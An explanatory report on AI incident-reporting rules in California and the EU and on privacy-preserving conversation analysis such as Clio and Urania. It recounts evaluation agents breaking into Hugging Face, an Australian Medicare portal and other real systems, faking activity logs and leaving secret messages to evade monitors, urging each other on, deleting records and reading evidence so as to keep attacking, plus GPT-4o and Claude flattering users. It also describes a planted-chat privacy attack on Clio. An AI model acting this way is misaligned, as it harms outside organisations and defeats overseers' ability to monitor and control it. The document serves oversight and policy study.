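In early September, a day after outside researchers published their findings on the German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company would within weeks publish its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

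Such a framework could be useful because the laws are so narrow. It could cover strange behaviour that has hurt nobody, which researchers often most want to know about. But OpenAI would write the thresholds, decide whether an event met them, and be free to change them later. In the wiki case, the researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the site's edit history before the company said anything in public.

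### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders and employees can also file a report. The EU has three channels for this, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains who can use each.

Any person or organisation can use the complaints tool to report a suspected breach of the Act by a provider or deployer under the AI Office's authority. Complainants must identify themselves, say what happened and name the country. The AI Office reviews the complaint confidentially and can pass it to a national authority. But the tool does not cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, including the duty to report serious incidents.

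Complaints about those duties go through a narrower channel, open only to companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The maker of the hiring tool could use it to complain about its model supplier, but neither the supermarket that bought the finished tool nor a rejected applicant could.

The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can stay anonymous throughout, answering the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is probably the most valuable channel for incidents in training or internal use, where there are no customers to complain. An engineer may also know which log to ask for and how soon it will be automatically deleted.

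In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI engineer could have used the whistleblower tool. Hugging Face could not have used the complaints tool to argue that OpenAI had broken Article 55, and it could have used the channel for system builders only if it was building on an OpenAI model. It could still have written to the AI Office, but a victim with the best independent logs of an attack should have a formal way to submit them. SB 53, by contrast, lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. It also protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

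### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Three of the four categories do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. That leaves deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena split this category into three conditions, and an incident must meet all three.

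First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the official had spoken, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation. It found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving a monitor.

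The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. Their reading fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. If the exclusion were as broad as KQED reported, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by pointing out that some test was in progress.

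The last condition, that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena doubt that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries meets it. There is a fair argument that it does, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both, though with consequences far below the law's threshold. One could reasonably conclude that a much worse attack had become more likely, or that the agents had merely exploited a badly secured test.

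The METR findings make the case for a report stronger than the official's answer suggests, but it is still not clear, and the company first decides whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive or the risk had risen, even though a report is meant to start such an investigation. They would prefer to base the requirement on whether an event was unexpected, revealed dangerous capabilities or exposed a security failure. A company could send a short notice first and the details later.

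The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, since AI companies suffer ordinary phishing attacks and the office would learn little from reports of them. But a rule could exclude those attacks and still cover an AI company's own agents breaking into another business.

OpenAI now wants the law to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential data. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and some near misses might too, because the proposal says "could". The German wiki incident probably would not, because the agents seem to have taken no confidential information from the wiki.

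### Whether the EU required one

According to a Commission official in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI seems to have met the Code's five-day limit, since it learned of the breach about a week after 11 July and went public on 21 July. Its timing looks worse if the five days should be counted from May, when, according to Mission Local, OpenAI detected irregular activity, though the agents had not yet reached Hugging Face then.

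A company's decision to report an incident does not prove that the law required it to. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays details from that article, the AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the topics is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

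The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exempts the breach, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He adds that Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, similarly told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent had been put into service by escaping from a test.

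The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing such as OpenAI's, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, gives the first point some support. It says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties cover some internal use. The argument that they apply is quite strong if OpenAI's engineers use an unreleased model to write the code behind ChatGPT, but weaker for an evaluation, whose purpose is to measure the model.

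The other answer comes from an unnamed Commission official quoted by Euronews, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power to act after an escape, but Article 2(8) does not mention escapes.

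The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI did not intend to run such a trial. A better argument may be that breaking into another company's servers is not a "testing activity", even if it began as one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes.

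The wording of Article 55 also provides a reply to Küsters' point about it. The article puts the duty on "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and OpenAI was already one because of the models it sells. The article does not explicitly require the incident to involve one of those models. The Code's commitment on serious incidents goes further and covers a model's entire life, including development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

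If the Act does apply, the breach must still count as a serious incident to be reportable. Fischer and Presta doubt that it does, because they see no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Of these, an infringement of fundamental rights is the most plausible. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so the answer could depend on whether the agents obtained data about Hugging Face's users. KQED reported in July that this was still unclear. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident far better.

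Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The first conclusion is open to question while the exemption in Article 2(8) remains unchanged. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment is "not enough for legal certainty", and that the Act would need updating if the exemption really covered models that break out.

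The second half is easier to accept. Under the official's test, an agent that escapes its sandbox but stays on the developer's own servers has no effect on the EU market, so the Commission would not enforce the Act. OpenAI's agents were in roughly that position before they reached the internet. According to Küsters, they had set up a shared message board inside the company's systems and rebuilt it within two days of OpenAI removing it. A report at that point would have been the most useful, because harm to Hugging Face could still have been prevented.

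## How can private conversations be studied without people reading them?

Incident reports cover a small number of serious events. Most use of AI consists of ordinary conversations that nobody reports, and providers hold many millions of them. These conversations could show an overseer what people use a model for and how it responds to them, but they also contain medical histories, business plans and marriage troubles. Several providers therefore have AI models read the conversations and give analysts only summaries and statistics.

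### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). Suppose Maria, a tenant in Springfield, asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for help with a letter to her landlord about mould. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Maria's conversation becomes something like "write a complaint to a landlord about mould".
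2. Another model converts this summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Maria's request ends up near other housing complaints, even ones that share no words with hers.
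3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from the cluster, along with some from just outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.
5. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start at "legal and housing advice" and work down to letters about mould.

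Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024, so a provider can easily afford to repeat the analysis every week.

### How well it worked

To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew, in 15 languages and spread over 20 topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the synthetic conversations worse. The lower figure matters more to an overseer, since harmful uses are usually the ones under investigation.

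Anthropic also checked how much private information remained after each step. A model rated 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (the text could identify an individual) to 5 (it contains no identifying details). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

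Anthropic then used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude scored how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and Anthropic compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements revealed mistakes by the classifiers. They had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job applications, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. This is a good way to use one model to find another's mistakes, but it cannot find harms that both miss.

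### Fixed categories

OpenAI took a different approach in its study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's software first removed personal details from the messages. Five classifiers then sorted the messages into categories the researchers had chosen in advance, with up to 333 labels per classifier. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the study covered more than a million conversations, and when the researchers combined the messages with other data about users, they saw results only for groups of at least 100 people.

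Nearly 80% of the conversations fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. People asked for advice or information in 49% of messages, wanted the model to carry out a task in 40%, and expressed themselves in the remaining 11%.

Fixed categories are better for counting. If the share of health questions doubles in a year, an analyst can be fairly confident that the change is real. Clio's clusters are harder to compare over time because two runs produce different clusters even on the same data. But a classifier misses any use that has no label, whereas Clio could in principle show that thousands of people had started asking Claude to interpret their blood tests, even if nobody at Anthropic had thought to look for it.

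### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee that a published result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular conversation is in the data.

Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let E be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such x, x′ and E:

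Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, because e^ε is then close to 1 and a single conversation can barely change the probability of any output. The δ allows for a tiny chance that this limit fails.

Suppose Maria's landlord suspects that she has complained about him to Claude. The data contain 130 conversations about mould if they include hers and 129 if they don't. Anthropic adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. The random number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step from 0.

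The landlord reads that there were 130 conversations. If Maria's conversation was counted, the random number added to the count was 0, which had a probability of 1/3. If it wasn't, the random number was +1, which had a probability of 1/6. The published figure is therefore twice as likely if she complained, and no other figure would give him stronger evidence. Here e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69, and δ is 0. If he previously thought there was a 50% chance that she had complained, he can now be at most 67% sure.

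### What Urania gained and lost

Adding noise to a count is easy, but Clio publishes text, and Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to give a formal privacy guarantee for rich descriptions. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, describes a way to provide one. The system finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters that seem too small. In each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to another model. That model writes the description without seeing any conversations or summaries, so it has no private details to repeat.

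Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio it preserved. Each noisy step, including the choice of the keyword list, accounts for part of the total ε. The table adds these parts and shows the largest factor by which one conversation could change the probability of an output, ignoring δ.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Topics preserved |
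|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 148 | 8% |

At the high setting, Urania lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300. One reason is that the noise moved many cluster centres to places with hardly any conversations nearby. Even at the high setting, the guarantee is far weaker than in Maria's example, where the factor was 2. But these factors describe the worst case, and actual leaks may be much smaller.

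More encouragingly, evaluators preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time, although the evaluators were language models. When they scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. The comparison also used randomly chosen conversations, so it provides little evidence about the uncommon topics that Urania dropped.

The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has had fifty conversations. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to protect all of a user's conversations together.

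Google has since used the method on its own data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images. *SHIP* (2026) introduces a newer differentially private system and compares it with Urania and other methods.

### Can someone extract private details on purpose?

Anthropic's 2024 audit checked for details leaked by accident. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Clio on their own computers to test what a determined attacker could extract. In each run, they mixed 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, with one synthetic chat in which a user described symptoms and mentioned a disease. The attacker, who knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, could add specially written chats to the data and then read the cluster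 descriptions to try to learn the disease.

When Claude models ran the system, the most successful version of the attack identified the disease for 39 of 100 users. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22. When Alibaba's Qwen models ran the system instead, the attack succeeded for 81. The attacker could also guess only when a description named a disease. With Claude models, this left only 17 guesses, but all were correct.

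The attack worked less often with more data. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of users in a set of 1,000 chats, but 2% in a set of 100,000. Every guess the attacker made was still correct, though, and 2% is a high rate for exposing something as sensitive as a cancer diagnosis.

In the experiment's worst result, the model that is supposed to remove identifying descriptions flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had given away a disease. This held across all four families of models, and more than half of the descriptions received the top privacy score. The reasons the model gave were that the descriptions contained no names and that ages and genders are common. Its 98% accuracy in Anthropic's test is therefore little evidence of how well it protects against someone who combines harmless-looking details.

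The attack was less successful against Urania. With ε at 25, again using Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident guesses were right. With ε at 50 the figure rose to 65%, and with Qwen it reached 100%. Kairouz also co-wrote Urania, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

Anthropic commissioned an audit in 2026, before it published clusters from a pilot with outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters and did not succeed. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description included some of the project's distinctive phrases.

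The auditors worked only from the published clusters. Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats impractical because the attacker would not know the researchers' questions or the sample dates in advance, random sampling would exclude most of the planted chats, and staff read every cluster description before releasing it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may well know a study's design, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages.

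Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for an occasional study with secret dates. It would be less convincing if a regulator required the same report every quarter, because an attacker could then predict both the questions and the dates.

### What the clusters reveal about the model

The 94% accuracy figure is for conversation topics, which mostly reflect what users want. An overseer could learn from Maria's cluster that many people ask Claude for letters to landlords, but not whether Claude had cited a housing law that does not exist.

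An analyst can ask Clio about the model instead, for example whether the assistant pushed back at any point. But Anthropic warns outside researchers that its published accuracy figures do not apply to such questions. If the analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster in which Claude merely agreed with users may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories, not these clusters, to estimate how common a harm is.

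Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Who's in Charge?*. They studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could disempower the user in three ways: the user might come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the three dangers in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It then described what had happened, and the researchers clustered these descriptions with Clio's method to show what the conversations were like.

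Potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, users believed they were the target of a conspiracy, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

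These rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three dangers. For software development, which made up around 40% of the total, the figure was less than 1%. An overseer who saw only the overall rate would greatly underestimate the problem for people who ask Claude about their relationships.

In the study, when Claude reinforced false beliefs, it usually did so by flattering and agreeing with the user, and seldom by making things up. Users had often asked for that reassurance. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A provider that relied on complaints and ratings could therefore miss the problem, or even make it worse by training its model on them.

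Sharma and colleagues argue that their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since somebody who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. The first filter also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. But errors in the ratings could push the figures for potential harm in either direction. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a generous test on a four-level scale, since it counts a "severe" from the model as a match for a "moderate" from a person. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

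### Protecting people hides rare events

Suppose Claude wrongly tells 20 tenants that they may stop paying rent, and their landlords evict them. If the minimum cluster size is 50, Clio will drop these conversations or merge them into a larger cluster about disputes with landlords. An outside analyst would probably never learn of the mistake. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, even those that could have very serious consequences.

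With differential privacy, the limit follows from the formula. If a report mentions a planned poisoning only when somebody has discussed one with the model, the probability of a mention without such a conversation is zero. The formula multiplies that zero by e^ε and adds δ, so if there is exactly one such conversation, the probability that the report mentions it is at most δ. Annamalai and colleagues set δ to one in 100,000 in their test of Urania. No algorithm can avoid this limit while keeping the guarantee, so the protection that hides Maria from her landlord also hides the poisoner from the overseer.

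Whether similar conversations form a cluster depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. In the disempowerment study, 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations was still more than 1,100, enough to form several clusters. A bigger sample can therefore help an overseer find a fault that recurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, but not a fault that happens only once.

Anthropic avoids the trade-off in its own safety work by turning off some of the protections. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. It found a network of accounts using Claude to mass-produce keywords for search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. Providers can also search raw transcripts for misbehaviour by the model.

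Outsiders see only the protected version, and it may become less detailed. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum cluster sizes. It could partly make up for the lost detail by publishing how many conversations were in the clusters it removed and how concerning its classifiers had rated them, so that overseers would at least know how much was missing.

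### Who asks the questions?

For a long time the providers also chose the questions. In OpenAI's study and Anthropic's early ones, the companies investigated what they wanted to know and could publish without embarrassment.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot partly changed this. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each wrote their own questions for about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It agreed that the researchers could publish unwelcome findings, and limited its right to review their work to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

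The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This contradicts earlier research suggesting that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The finding also shows why outsiders should be able to ask their own questions, although this question was again mainly about what users wanted.

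Anthropic still controlled much of the process. It picked partners it already knew, drew the samples and decided which results to hand over. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. There are good reasons not to publish such instructions, but a regulator would want to know which safeguards had failed. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading clusters.

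The researchers could not check this themselves because they never saw the conversations. They had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the original text. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude conversations, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on the Claude data. Without a court order for the chat logs, an outsider has little chance of catching such an error unless the company points it out.

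The pilot and the published Clio results also leave out most business use, because they exclude customers on Anthropic's business plans and those who connect their own software to its models. So the supermarket's hiring tool and the hospital's glove-ordering agent would not appear in any of these studies, however many other organisations used the same set-up.

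## What have records revealed that testing missed?

The best-documented failure in public use is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI watched user feedback and early usage for two days, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

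### Why the tests of GPT-4o looked good

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. The update generally did well on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, conversation and personality. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, which does not include flattery. In a small A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, people seemed to like the new one. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said it felt slightly off. But OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it.

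So testing did pick up some sign of the problem. A few experts were uneasy, but OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results, which it later called the wrong decision.

More testing of the same kind might not have helped, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is about to resign by text message, the model calls him brave, and he presses thumbs up. The training would reward replies like this one, and his rating would count as a success in the A/B test. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude.

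OpenAI also wrote that it had not previously seen how much people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery can do far more damage than in a request for a spreadsheet formula. Usage records could show this reliance, which no test of the model alone could have revealed.

OpenAI has since also started using models to search old ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain the change. This could uncover failures nobody had thought to test for, but it would probably miss the man who resigned at midnight, because he was delighted.

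### Hugging Face: the first signs came in May

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the Hugging Face breach, which arose in internal evaluations, back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Many of these training runs were supposed to keep agents apart and off the internet, but two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to the next incident did not know about this message board or understand its significance.

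That incident began on 4 July, when heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' messages, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI got its first useful alert on 19 July, about unusual use of credentials on its own systems. Staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. OpenAI therefore made the discovery eight days after the break-in and 68 days after the first note.

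OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely and improving its monitoring techniques, so the comparison is favourable to the software.

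The transcripts also contain information that an evaluation score leaves out. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A score would record those only as failures, but the transcripts show what the agents did when they were stuck. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they had read about a stricter public version of the test and kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

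Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others read the message board and refused to take part. A test of one agent on its own would have shown neither reaction.

The implications for ChatGPT are less clear. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking tasks. This tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident separately, under an agreement that let OpenAI redact non-public information.

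### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing its old records and found, among other things, that an agent had breached an Australian government website in June during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare.

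The agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public and wrote a small test file to the server, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell Australia, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

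The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia did not see it for almost 36 hours and did not confirm the weakness in its portal until 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. Its systems had also failed to detect the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

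Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's models had accessed four agencies in June. On the same day, OpenAI found that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and accessed old, non-public data about bushfires. It told the state government after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI could evidently investigate and notify much faster than it had in the Medicare case, but it had still taken about three months to discover the access because it had so much data to search.

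OpenAI put the records at about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* says a person would need 66 million years to read them all, so OpenAI uses AI to help, which costs more than $500,000 a day. When OpenAI published these figures, about seven weeks after finding the Medicare breach, it was still working backwards through the records month by month.

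By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Its agents had not necessarily broken into all of them, because the company also sends a notice when it is unclear whether the information was supposed to be public. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that Hugging Face remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

### Anthropic's three searches

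OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. It sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

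In each evaluation, Claude had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computer. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before examining it.

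Anthropic had used an AI agent for this search to disclose any incidents quickly, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR's independent investigation, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task and had then broken into third parties' systems. METR did not find the incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either without having to prepare the files for METR.

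Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and logs of agents working under other agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That the method caught all four is somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The total of four excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

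Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the monitors found several configuration errors that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Some of these cases could reasonably count as near misses.

### A second reading of the same transcripts

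In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It cited as evidence Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

To test those statements, researchers edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript and restarted the model from points partway through. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise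 that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task, and had been reckless.

The later assessment was less favourable on other points too. It reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model stopped, because it was the newest of the three models. But when researchers reran parts of that transcript, the model continued its attack in most cases, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

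Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. After the incidents, it built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

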